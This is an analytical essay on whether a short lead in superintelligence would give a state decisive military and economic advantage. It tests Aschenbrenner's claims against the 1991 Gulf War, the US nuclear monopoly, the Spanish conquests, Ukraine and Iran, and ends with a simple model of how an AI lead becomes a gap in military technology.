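# Whether a short lead in superintelligence would give decisive military and economic advantage

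## The 2024 claim and what "decisive" means

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and AI researchers, strategists and officials disagree about what would happen if one country succeeded first. Some expect even a short lead to give that country a decisive military and economic advantage. The best-known case for this view is "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He argued that a country one to three years ahead could beat its rivals as completely as the US-led coalition beat Iraq in 1991, and that nuclear weapons would probably not save a rival from defeat.

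The idea of an AI race has since reached the US government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces it from a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of a programme like the Manhattan Project to President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Much of the case for hurrying depends on how large an advantage the winner would gain. If a country that develops superintelligence a year later could still compete, there is less reason to take risks to be first.

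### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is well beyond that. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. The quick route from AGI to superintelligence would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research drive rapid progress. Better systems devise better training methods and help design better chips and make more of them, so each generation of systems develops the next one faster. Something like the early stages may have begun. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors.

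A lead is the time between one country reaching a given level of AI and its rival reaching it. If American companies built superintelligence in January 2030 and Chinese companies in January 2032, the American lead would be two years. Time is an imperfect measure of advantage because systems two years apart can be nearly equal when progress is slow but vastly unequal during an intelligence explosion.

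The kind of lead also matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that the United States might own the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China runs AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks the important lead is a difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other. Aschenbrenner's claim concerns only the date of superintelligence, and a country could reach it first and still have fewer shipyards than its rival.

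### Three claims in one chapter

Aschenbrenner makes three claims about military advantage, and they differ in how long a lead they require and how much it buys.

Aschenbrenner's most cautious comparison is to the Gulf War. A lead of one, two or three years, he writes, "could mean as utterly decisive a military advantage as the US coalition had" over Iraq. He puts the coalition's technological edge at 20 to 30 years and stresses how ordinary it was: guided munitions, early stealth, better sensors and tank sights. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, compressing a century of military progress into less than ten years. An army would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth and precision weapons. At a rate of a century per decade, a lead of two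 or three years would produce the 20-to-30-year gap he describes in the Gulf War. A one-year lead would produce a gap of only about ten years, too small to match his comparison unless progress were even faster.

Aschenbrenner makes a much bolder claim about nuclear powers. He writes that "a couple years of lead on superintelligence would mean complete dominance", even over a state with a working deterrent. The leader could carry out a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy or disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. He suggests several ways to do this. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile land-based launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. New methods might also be discovered,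 such as a way to switch the weapons off from a distance.

These are conjectures about future weapons, and the one real event Aschenbrenner cites gives them weak support. By his account, Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of the 300 missiles in an Iranian attack, which means three got through. Conventional warheads do local damage, but three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities, so the same interception rate would be a poor basis for attacking a nuclear power.

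Aschenbrenner's last claim is that if the intelligence explosion is fast, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months might separate a roughly human-level system from a substantially superhuman one. The leading side might not have to re-equip its forces. It could shut down the other side's military by hacking, threaten every opposing leader and official with small drone swarms, or develop new biological weapons. The drones and pathogens would work mostly by coercion, since they might frighten a government into giving way while its army and missiles were still intact. Aschenbrenner does not discuss whether a frightened government with nuclear weapons would give way.

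He is no less confident in his larger claims. He writes that a lead "could" bring victory over an army like Iraq's, but that a lead of about the same length "would" bring complete dominance over a nuclear power, a far harder opponent. He uses "plausible" and "perhaps" only for the claim about months.

Aschenbrenner also expects economic dominance. Once robots can do physical labour, he thinks an industrial explosion could follow, in which robots and AI build more robots and factories and output grows by tens of per cent a year. Within a decade at most, the leader's economy would be far larger than the follower's and could build billions of drones. This is close to what the research organisation RAND calls decisive economic advantage, a self-reinforcing economic lead that grows until the follower can no longer restore balance. But a rival two years behind would have its own superintelligence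 for most of that decade, and presumably its own robot factories.

### The premises

Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows "the limits of science" or the many frictions that could slow things down. He replies that a decisive advantage requires no godlike advances, and that within a matter of years "pre-superintelligence militaries would become hopelessly outclassed". This is a fairly good answer about the limits of science, because the coalition's equipment in 1991 was a modest step beyond Iraq's, and it would be strange if physics allowed no further step of that size. It is much less convincing about frictions, since the coalition had spent years building those weapons and training people to use them.

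The phrase "pre-superintelligence militaries" also applies to a country two years behind for only two years, after which that country has superintelligence too. To dominate it for longer, the leader must either use its advantage within those two years or convert it into something that the follower's own superintelligence cannot undo.

Written out as an argument, the claim has five premises:

1. A short lead yields decades of military technology.
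2. The leader turns that technology into weapons and industry in time.
3. The new weapons overcome nuclear deterrence.
4. The rival neither catches up nor strikes first.
5. The leader controls its AI.

Only dominance over a nuclear power requires all five premises. A victory like the Gulf War over a country without nuclear weapons doesn't require the premise about deterrence. A victory within months wouldn't require most of the premise about weapons and industry if hacking alone achieved it, which is much of the appeal of that scenario. Where all five premises are necessary, if each independently had an 80% chance of being true, all five would hold about one time in three. The premises are not really independent, since a very large technology gap would make deterrence easier to defeat and catching up harder. The figure therefore only illustrates that five premises can each be likely without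 being likely to all hold.

Aschenbrenner himself gives reasons to think the rival might catch up or strike. He thinks China could build more power plants and computing clusters than the United States, and could steal the key algorithms or even a finished model if American laboratories remained as poorly guarded as they were in 2024. In a footnote he adds that countries will have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy has gained "a sufficient physical advantage", for instance in missile defence or drone swarms. He is assuming a period in which the leader has superintelligence but not yet the weapons, which would make it both threatening and open to attack.

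Aschenbrenner thinks the leader may have to pause for about six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe, and he values a two-year lead largely because it leaves room for such pauses. A pause that long would use up a lead of only a few months, so a country that hopes to win by months has to gamble that its AI will obey. He writes that a two-month lead leaves "no margin at all for safety".

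Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, find that this premise about control divides two groups who both expect superintelligence soon and expect it to be overwhelmingly powerful. Holders of what the paper calls the dominance doctrine think its makers can keep it under control, while holders of the extinction doctrine think nobody can, so a country gains nothing by building it first. A more sceptical group, who hold the replacement doctrine, expect AI to automate a great deal of work without giving any state military technology that prevails over all others, so they reject the argument whether or not AI can be controlled.

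### Grades of advantage

Writers use "decisive" for quite different degrees of superiority, and how strong the premises must be depends on which degree a writer means.

A decisive military advantage, in the plain sense, is superiority great enough to defeat a rival's forces while suffering few losses. It is always relative to a particular opponent. The coalition had such an advantage over Iraq in 1991, but we can't infer from this how it would have fared against the Soviet Union.

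In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two grades above that, both of which a state might get from an AI-built "superweapon". With "subnuclear dominance", a state can project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays in place. Their examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals' fate up to one state. That would take something like sensors that can find submarines throughout the oceans, a way to pinpoint every mobile launcher, or a missile defence that removes the other side's ability to strike back.

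The border between the two is less firm than the examples suggest. A nuclear-armed government that lost its power grid, water supply and banks to a cyberweapon in an afternoon might well consider nuclear retaliation, so whether the weapon stays "subnuclear" would depend as much on the victim's decision as on the weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that a nation with superintelligence could overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, but only if it is the sole possessor. If a rival is a year or two behind, that condition holds only until the rival catches up.

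The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most demanding definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where a decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, notes that the level required depends on the era, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to threaten destruction, because the dominant party perhaps has to be safe from existing and future attacks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a state with powerful AI could reassure others, sets a standard under which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and sustain that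 position indefinitely.

Bostrom's definition leaves open how sure the holder must be of success. Readers debated this in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an instalment of an online reading group on his book. Joshua Fox proposed that the United States may have met the definition just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs and could have attacked Soviet cities. Another commenter doubted it because the Soviet Union had already survived losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A third argued that a government with even odds of world hegemony or its own destruction would probably decline the bet. Even an enormous advantage may therefore be useless to a cautious government, so in practice "sufficient" has to mean sufficient to succeed at a risk that a real government would accept.

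### A state that cannot safely invade North Korea

Even a state that could win any conventional battle could not safely invade North Korea, because a government in Pyongyang facing its own destruction might fire nuclear missiles at Seoul, Tokyo or the invader's cities. It is therefore unclear how decisive that state's advantage would be.

Under the plain military definition, the answer depends on which forces the state has to defeat and what counts as a loss. It can defeat North Korea's army, navy and air force with few losses. It cannot do so if it must also defeat the nuclear missiles, or if a destroyed city counts among the campaign's losses. The state does have subnuclear dominance. At that level, "subdue" can mean blockading North Korea, sinking its ships and driving its troops out of any third country, without being able to safely decide who governs in Pyongyang. The state clearly lacks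 a strategic monopoly.

A decisive strategic advantage is also out of reach, because the reason for sparing North Korea applies to every nuclear state, and more strongly to those with larger arsenals and longer-range missiles. The leader would therefore fall short of ruling everywhere except North Korea, which might count as world domination in all but name. If the United States were the leader, the exceptions would include China, India, Russia and Pakistan, and the nuclear states together would hold about two-fifths of the world's people.

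North Korea is poor, technologically backward and unable to dominate anyone, yet its nuclear weapons are enough to rule out the outcome Aschenbrenner describes. A state needs far less power to refuse to submit than to make others submit. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so the Gulf War, however lopsided, is at most evidence about dominance below the nuclear level. Such dominance would still matter a great deal, since it might decide a war over Taiwan or command of the sea lanes. But the claim of "complete dominance" over China depends on the premise about nuclear deterrence, which the Gulf War does not support.

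### Who holds the view in 2026

Amodei has become one of its most prominent advocates, though his version differs. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that if AI soon amounts to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", it is likely to be the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation. He imagines a hundred million such geniuses, with ten million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. He writes that a nation with powerful AI facing a rival three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

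Taken literally, that is a far stronger claim than Aschenbrenner's. More than four centuries separate medieval swordsmen from those Marines, compared with 20 or 30 years in the Gulf War example. Amodei gives no calculation that turns three years into four centuries. It is probably better to read the image as meaning "hopelessly lopsided". It also leaves out the factories that made the Marines' rifles and landing craft.

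Amodei's September essay proposed that AI companies slow down, but by Bauschard's account he argues that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns that such projects will run the risk of losing control of their AI, and that if they avoid this they could still "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones steered by AI. Amodei presents this as agreement with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. In June, Bessent had named China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

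The quoted passage mentions drones but not nuclear arsenals, so it commits Amodei to a claim closer to subnuclear dominance than to a strategic monopoly. He held the same position in November, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and recommended talks with China on AI safety alongside continued export controls. He evidently thinks a lead is very valuable and still wants everyone to go more slowly. His company had made a similar argument in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*.

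Bauschard objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but then treats the same systems as obedient instruments of the state when he discusses China. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei makes control of the AI a condition of Chinese military dominance ("even if they avoid those risks"), as the argument requires. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks how an advantage in models becomes domination on a battlefield, which also requires minerals, energy, factories and trained units.

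The main sceptics besides Bauschard are James Fearon, a political scientist, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence; Paul Scharre, a military analyst, who doubts that brilliant ideas will get through procurement and production quickly; and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who doubt in *Against racing to AGI* that anyone will get a large enough lead. They consider the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. If that is right, better AI would bring useful gains, but a decisive strategic advantage would require a rapid and very large lead, enough to undermine nuclear deterrence through new kinds of weapons or much better strategic decisions. They think such a lead would be hard to establish, and that a rival who saw it coming might turn to sabotage or even missile strikes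 before it arrived.

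## What past military leads achieved

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out early in 1991. By his account, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had ample time to dig in, and an attacker normally needs three to five times as many soldiers as a dug-in defender. The coalition still destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

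### Checking the figures

The coalition's losses were, if anything, lighter than he implies. Enemy action caused only 147 of the 292 deaths. The US Army's operations staff reported that Iraqi fire had destroyed none of its Abrams tanks. Of the nine it lost, friendly fire destroyed seven, and American troops blew up the other two to prevent their capture.

The figure of 3,000 Iraqi tanks is plausible too. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the defence analyst Stephen Biddle (1996) estimates that Iraq lost about 48 per cent of its tanks to bombing and had some 2,000 left, which implies that about 1,850 were lost before the ground war began. One American corps then destroyed up to 1,350 more. But the 100-hour ground war followed more than five weeks of air attack, which Aschenbrenner leaves out.

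He is wrong about the size of the armies. The political scientist John Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, notes that a standard reference book ranked Iraq's forces sixth at best, and lower still without reservists. American intelligence believed that about 545,000 Iraqi troops were in and around Kuwait. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) reports that a later US Air Force survey found only 336,000, because units were undermanned and many soldiers were on leave. Mueller, adding up the prisoners, the dead and those who escaped, thinks there may have been fewer than 200,000. The coalition had 605,000 troops, rising to 795,000, so it outnumbered the Iraqis by about two to one and perhaps four to one.

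Nobody knows how many Iraqis died. Conetta (2003), in *The Wages of War*, estimates 20,000 to 26,000. He applies the average loss from bombing that captured officers reported, 2.5 per cent, to 360,000 troops, which gives 9,000 dead. He then adds estimates for airfields and other bases and for the ground fighting. According to Frontline's *Iraqi death toll*, the Air Force survey estimated 10,000 to 12,000 deaths in the air campaign and up to 10,000 casualties on the ground.

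Mueller thinks at most a few thousand died in and around Kuwait, because so few of the prisoners had wounds. The Independent reported a similar calculation by John Heidenrich, a former military intelligence analyst, who noted that only about 2,000 of 71,000 prisoners were wounded and put the maximum death toll at 6,500. Some of the badly wounded may have died or reached hospital before the coalition arrived, so this method could undercount the dead, but none of these estimates comes near 50,000. Aschenbrenner's further claim that "hundreds of thousands" were wounded or captured is almost certainly wrong, since the coalition took fewer than 87,000 prisoners.

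His account of the technology also claims too much. He lists better fighter jets and reconnaissance alongside guided munitions, stealth and sensors. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review of the air campaign by Congress's auditors, judged many of the claims for stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs overstated, misleading or impossible to verify. GAO found that aircraft dropped an average of 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones for each target they destroyed. Cloud, smoke and dust also hampered sensors that were supposed to work in any weather.

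Aschenbrenner gives no source for the gap of 20 to 30 years. Iraq's best tank, the Soviet T-72, entered service in the early 1970s and the American M1A1 in the mid-1980s, a difference of little more than a decade, although much of Iraq's other equipment was older. A smaller gap would help his argument, because a shorter lead in AI could produce a gap of that size, but only if the gap caused the war's result.

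### Biddle's explanation

Biddle asks why the coalition lost so few soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War. Fewer than one in 3,000 died, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland and France in 1939 and 1940. Even the best published forecast of casualties was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten.

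Biddle argues that the Coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War came from new weapons and Iraqi mistakes together, and that neither explains them alone. Iraqi mistakes gave the new weapons ideal targets, and the weapons made those mistakes far more damaging than they would have been in earlier wars. If advanced tanks were the whole explanation, troops without them should have suffered more. But the US Marines, who attacked in tanks from the 1960s without thermal sights or modern armour, lost fewer tanks than the Army did. Iraqi incompetence is not enough either, because earlier wars against equally poor armies brought heavier losses.

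Aschenbrenner's central case is the Battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map. On 26 February 1991 an American armoured cavalry regiment drove through a sandstorm into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. The regiment's leading troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley vehicles, hit 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles in the whole battle, while Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American. The Americans were the smaller force, so his point about the odds holds for this battle, but not for the war as a whole.

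The Republican Guard fought back, but badly. American crews heard small-arms fire hitting their vehicles, some Iraqi infantry hid until the tanks had passed and then fired rockets at them from behind, and the brigade's division counterattacked after dark. But the Iraqis had parked their tanks on the surface behind piles of loose sand, which were visible from thousands of metres away on the flat desert and could not stop a tank round. Their forward observers gave no warning. Many crews had left their vehicles because weeks of bombing had taught them that tanks were targets, and when the first shells landed they seem to have mistaken the attack for another air raid and gone to their shelters. The Americans hit with 85 per cent of their shots.

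The US Army and a defence research institute had recorded this battle in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. Biddle used simulations that varied two Iraqi mistakes (poor positions and lack of warning), two American technical advantages (thermal sights and control of the air) and the order of the American advance. The regiment had 68 armoured vehicles in the battle.

| Iraqi mistakes | American force | American vehicles lost |
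|---|---|---|
| Both, as in 1991 | As in 1991 | 2 |
| Poor positions only | As in 1991 | About 2 |
| No warning only | As in 1991 | 5 |
| Neither | As in 1991 | Almost 50 |
| Both | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions only | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Both | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Both | Full technology, strung-out advance | More than 25 |

Against a defence that made no mistakes, an American force with the same technology lost more than 70 per cent of its vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. Tanks in properly dug positions stay below ground until their own crews can see a target, so an attacker with a long-range sight cannot spot them from a distance. The fighting then takes place at close range, where the sight helps much less.

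The same table also shows that technology mattered. An Iraqi brigade that corrected only one of its two mistakes did hardly any better than the real one, because the attacker's lead was large enough that the defenders had to get nearly everything right. Biddle (1997) explains in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, a reply to his critics, that the simulation also gave the improved Iraqis American standards of performance in every other respect. Few armies could meet those standards. Biddle's best evidence that some can is the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, where a resident force with simulated T-72s almost always beats visiting units with M1A1s. But that force trains full-time on ground it knows well.

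### The case for technology and air power

Daryl Press, another political scientist, thought that the coalition had more advantages than it needed, and that either its technology or its skill would have been enough. One of his examples, as Biddle reports it, is the battle at Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks hit American ones at close range but failed to penetrate their armour. Biddle replies that the Iraqis shot very poorly, with at least 76 T-72s scoring between 4 and 11 hits at point-blank range, and that they still knocked out four M1 Abrams tanks by hitting the thinner armour on the sides and rear. The Army staff's report says instead that Iraqi fire destroyed no Abrams. Biddle takes his number from one of the Army's own histories, and the two accounts may differ over who fired or what counts as destroyed.

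Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Press wanted to explain a one-sided victory, while Biddle wanted to explain an unprecedentedly low loss rate. A decisive military advantage requires only victory at low cost, so Israel's 1967 victory would qualify. Biddle agrees that superior skill alone produced that victory. But this hardly helps Aschenbrenner, because if skill can bring a decisive victory without better weapons, such a victory is poor evidence that better weapons were responsible.

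Other critics gave most of the credit to air power. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts argued that bombing had left some fifty Iraqi divisions blind, battered and pinned down, and that the units still able to fight did not matter. Thomas Keaney, who co-wrote the Air Force survey's summary, took a similar view. Biddle answers that the Iraqis were still able to move about five divisions, with at least 600 tanks, into the path of the main American attack after the ground war had begun. They had also fought no better in the 1980s against Iran, whose air force hardly troubled them, so bombing can't have caused their incompetence. He accepts that air power mattered a great deal, partly because it drove crews out of their tanks.

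Trevor Dupuy, a military historian who had published a forecast of the Gulf War, reviewed his errors in March 1991. According to the Dupuy Institute, he concluded that he had underestimated the effects of bombing and the coalition's superiority in combat effectiveness, and had not anticipated that the Iraqis would be taken by surprise.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the main American attack went around the Iraqis' western flank, which they had left open even though, as Mueller notes, *Newsweek* had printed a map of almost exactly that plan two weeks earlier. He thinks most Iraqi soldiers had little intention of fighting. He argues that a few thousand committed troops in Kuwait City could have forced the coalition to choose between heavy casualties and destroying the city it had come to free.

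Biddle suggests that an Iraqi army with American equipment, and no more skill than it showed in 1991, would probably have lost about as badly, which is his most awkward suggestion for Aschenbrenner. None of Biddle's reruns tests this guess, but it is a reasonable one. If he is right, the coalition needed weapons of the 1991 standard and an enemy that made many mistakes, but not a technological lead over Iraq. China has had more than three decades to study the war, so there is little reason to expect it to make as many mistakes.

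### Four years of nuclear monopoly

Aschenbrenner also compares superintelligence with the atomic bomb, and writes that those who have superintelligence will dominate those who don't to a degree not seen since the atomic age began. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, which is longer than any of the leads he discusses.

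The United States won few concessions from Moscow while it alone had the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its control over Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. It also continued its own bomb programme. The American bomb may have helped to restrain Stalin, who did not shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin. Some people also credit it with the Soviet withdrawal from northern Iran in 1946, though Moscow faced other pressures there. In general, the bomb seems to have been more useful for discouraging new Soviet moves than for reversing earlier ones.

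One reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had atomic bombs is that its arsenal was tiny. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have answered an atomic attack by overrunning Western Europe. A country that led in superintelligence and had robot factories might not be so short of weapons. The other reason is that few Americans wanted to start another war, against a recent ally, and a larger arsenal would not have removed that reluctance. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would win ordinary international disputes, because nuclear powers have so often struggled in later wars against countries without nuclear weapons.

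### The conquistadors

The Spanish conquests are the usual example of a technological gap that neither courage nor numbers could overcome, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use them to illustrate what a sole possessor of superintelligence could do. At Cajamarca in Peru in 1532, Francisco Pizarro's 168 men captured the Inca emperor in the middle of his army and killed thousands of his followers without losing a man. The Spanish had steel, horses and guns, while the Inca had bronze, stone and cloth armour, a gap of thousands of years that has no parallel in modern warfare.

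Even so, the Spaniards had a great deal of help. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, the next year and killed several hundred Spaniards. He took the city in 1521 with tens of thousands of local allies, after a smallpox epidemic there. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war, and the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572. Farther south, the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback and forced the Spanish to abandon their towns beyond the Biobío river after 1598.

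The comparison therefore supports Hendrycks and colleagues on one point, that an enormous technology gap can let a few hundred people do what their numbers would otherwise make impossible. The comparison doesn't show that the gap was enough for conquest, and the Mapuche had closed part of it within two generations. A state using superintelligence might find allies among its rival's enemies, as Cortés did, but it could not count on an epidemic that mostly spared its own side unless it was willing to create one.

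### Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine is a better guide to what happens when two competent armies keep learning. Each side concentrates on countering whatever gives the other an advantage. When drones became deadly to anyone moving near the front, both sides responded, as Weisiger notes, with jammers and plain netting. Jamming also threw off American satellite-guided shells, which had been very accurate when they first arrived. Engineers then steered drones through long fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect.

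These counters have seldom fully restored the old situation. Ukraine, with hardly any warships, used missiles and sea drones to push Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea, and the fleet did not regain control there. But Ukraine and Russia have similar levels of technology, so each could understand and copy what the other did within months. A military twenty years behind might be unable to do that.

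Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which 99 per cent of the weapons were intercepted. That attack was relatively easy to defend against, because more than half of the weapons were slow drones and Iran had let its intentions be known for days. Israel's defences did less well against later attacks. On 1 October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles with little warning, and satellite pictures showed around thirty impacts on a single Israeli air base. In the twelve-day war of June 2025 it fired more than 500. Israel's military put its interception rate at about 86 per cent, and the missiles that got through killed around thirty people.

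If he were writing now, he could make a better argument from Israel's own attacks. In June 2025 its air force won control of the sky over Tehran within days, killed many of Iran's senior commanders and lost no crewed aircraft. This is a clear case of a decisive conventional advantage, and it came from intelligence and preparation as well as from better aircraft. Yet Iran was still firing missiles on the last day, its government survived, and in 2026 Israel and the United States were at war with Iran again, with missiles striking countries around the Persian Gulf. (How far such defences could stop nuclear missiles is a separate question.)

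### Prepared defences and political control

Weisiger extends these lessons to AI by asking what a country that had built AGI could do with it in war, even if the AGI were a perfect intelligence. Opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so no plan wins every time. Germany's 1940 attack on France was a gamble, though it looks brilliant in hindsight, because the attackers could have been encircled if the Allies had understood the plan sooner. A perfect planner might pick the best gamble available, but it could still fail.

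His strongest point is that modern defences are very hard to break through. Modern firepower destroys troops who gather in one place, so armies scatter, hide and give up ground to gain time. In his words, "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense." An AI could find the way through with the fewest losses, but the attacker might still lose thousands of lives or machines. It would then have to replace its losses constantly, so production would limit what its intelligence could achieve. Defenders can use AI too, and he expects this to make well-supplied positions even harder to take.

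Weisiger's argument is convincing about better planning with weapons like today's, but less so about new kinds of weapon. He accepts that drone swarms or near-perfect surveillance might remove the features that make defence so strong, then relies on the war in Ukraine to argue that rivals will counter each innovation. That war is between near-equals, so it is weak evidence about whether a rival could counter a weapon it can't yet understand. Weisiger is also writing about AGI, which is far less capable than the systems Aschenbrenner describes.

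Weisiger's last argument is that military victory does not guarantee political control. The United States failed to establish the governments it wanted in Iraq and Afghanistan, but not because its forces were too weak. A conquered people that suspected every message of being AI propaganda might resist even harder. The Gulf War is another example of victory without political control, since Saddam Hussein remained in power for twelve years after losing it. The coalition had not declared an aim of removing him, but a state that seeks "complete dominance" would have to aim for at least that.

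Aschenbrenner offers a partial answer in a discussion of dictators. Millions of robotic police could watch a population without tiring or deserting, and they would replace soldiers who could be killed. Soldiers' deaths were a large part of why Americans gave up on Afghanistan. An occupier willing to use such a force might well keep control of a country. Democracies might not be willing, and the robots would have to be built and shipped first.

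### If the gap were wider

Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that superintelligence might open a wider gap than in any of these modern cases. Biddle's own work gives this some support. He says technology magnifies the effect of mistakes, and in his reruns a defence with one serious flaw lost almost as badly as one with two. What counts as a mistake also depends on the attacker's weapons. A deep pit hides a tank from a thermal sight on the ground but not from a small drone overhead, so a defence that was faultless in 1991 would be careless today. There might be no faultless defence against weapons from decades ahead.

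Biddle concedes that "gross inferiority" in equipment would surely be disabling in any era. An Iraqi army of 2091, he writes, would not suffer the fate of the 1991 army against an American force with 1991 weapons. Colonial history supports this. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 of its opponents in a morning and lost about fifty men. But Ethiopia had bought enough modern rifles and artillery to destroy an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

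Superintelligence might supply skill as well as technology. The coalition's crews had trained for years, and in simulated reruns of the battle their losses rose more than tenfold when they advanced in poor order. An AI that planned the advance, aimed the guns and looked for errors in the enemy's positions would improve both technology and skill, which Biddle thinks multiply each other's effects.

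I find this reply plausible, but it no longer relies on the ordinariness of the winning technology, which made the Gulf War such an attractive example.

Against an opponent as skilled as China, the advances would probably have to be greater than the coalition's in 1991, though they might not have to be godlike. At the rate of progress Aschenbrenner estimates, a lead of two or three years only matches the gap he gives for 1991. A gap like the one at Omdurman or Cajamarca would take a longer lead or much faster progress.

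## How many years of technology a short AI lead is worth

A two-year lead in AI becomes a twenty-year gap in military technology only if research speeds up about tenfold. Let r be the number of times faster that military research runs once AI does most of the thinking, and let L be the lead in years. If the follower travels the same path L years later, then

technology gap = r × L

counted in years of progress at the historical rate.

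Suppose that the United States builds superintelligence in January 2030 and China in January 2032, and that r is 10, so each country makes ten years' worth of progress per year once it has superintelligence. By January 2032, American laboratories have made 20 years' worth of progress and Chinese laboratories, still working at the old pace, have made two. If the two countries began with equally advanced weapons, the United States is then 18 years ahead. It is 20 years ahead only if China began two years behind. The gap grows steadily over the two years, so in January 2031 it is nine years if they began level. After January 2032 both countries advance at the same rate, and the gap stays constant.

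| Lead | r = 2 | r = 5 | r = 10 | r = 20 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 1 year | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 years | 4 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 years | 6 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects a century of technological progress in less than a decade, which means an r of at least 10. His illustration, which fits roughly the progress from 1914 to 1991 into six years, implies an r of about 13. At that rate, a one-year lead would be worth 13 years of technology and a two-year lead 26. To match his Gulf War comparison, a one-year lead would need an r of at least 20, and a three-month lead would need at least 80.

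The amount of military progress made in a year also varies. Fighters went from biplanes in the mid-1930s to supersonic jets in the mid-1950s, but the US Air Force still flies the B-52 bomber, which entered service in 1955. If "the historical rate" means the pace of recent decades, a 20-year gap may be worth less on the battlefield than a comparison with the whole twentieth century suggests.

When r is still rising, the gap is the progress the leader made in the last L years. If r is 5 in the first year, 10 in the second and 20 in the third, a one-year lead is worth only 5 years of technology at the end of the first year. It is worth 20 at the end of the third, when the follower has had superintelligence for two years. The gap can also shrink. If AI uses up the easier discoveries and r drops back to 5 in the fourth year, the lead is again worth 5 years at the end of that year.

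### The case for a large r

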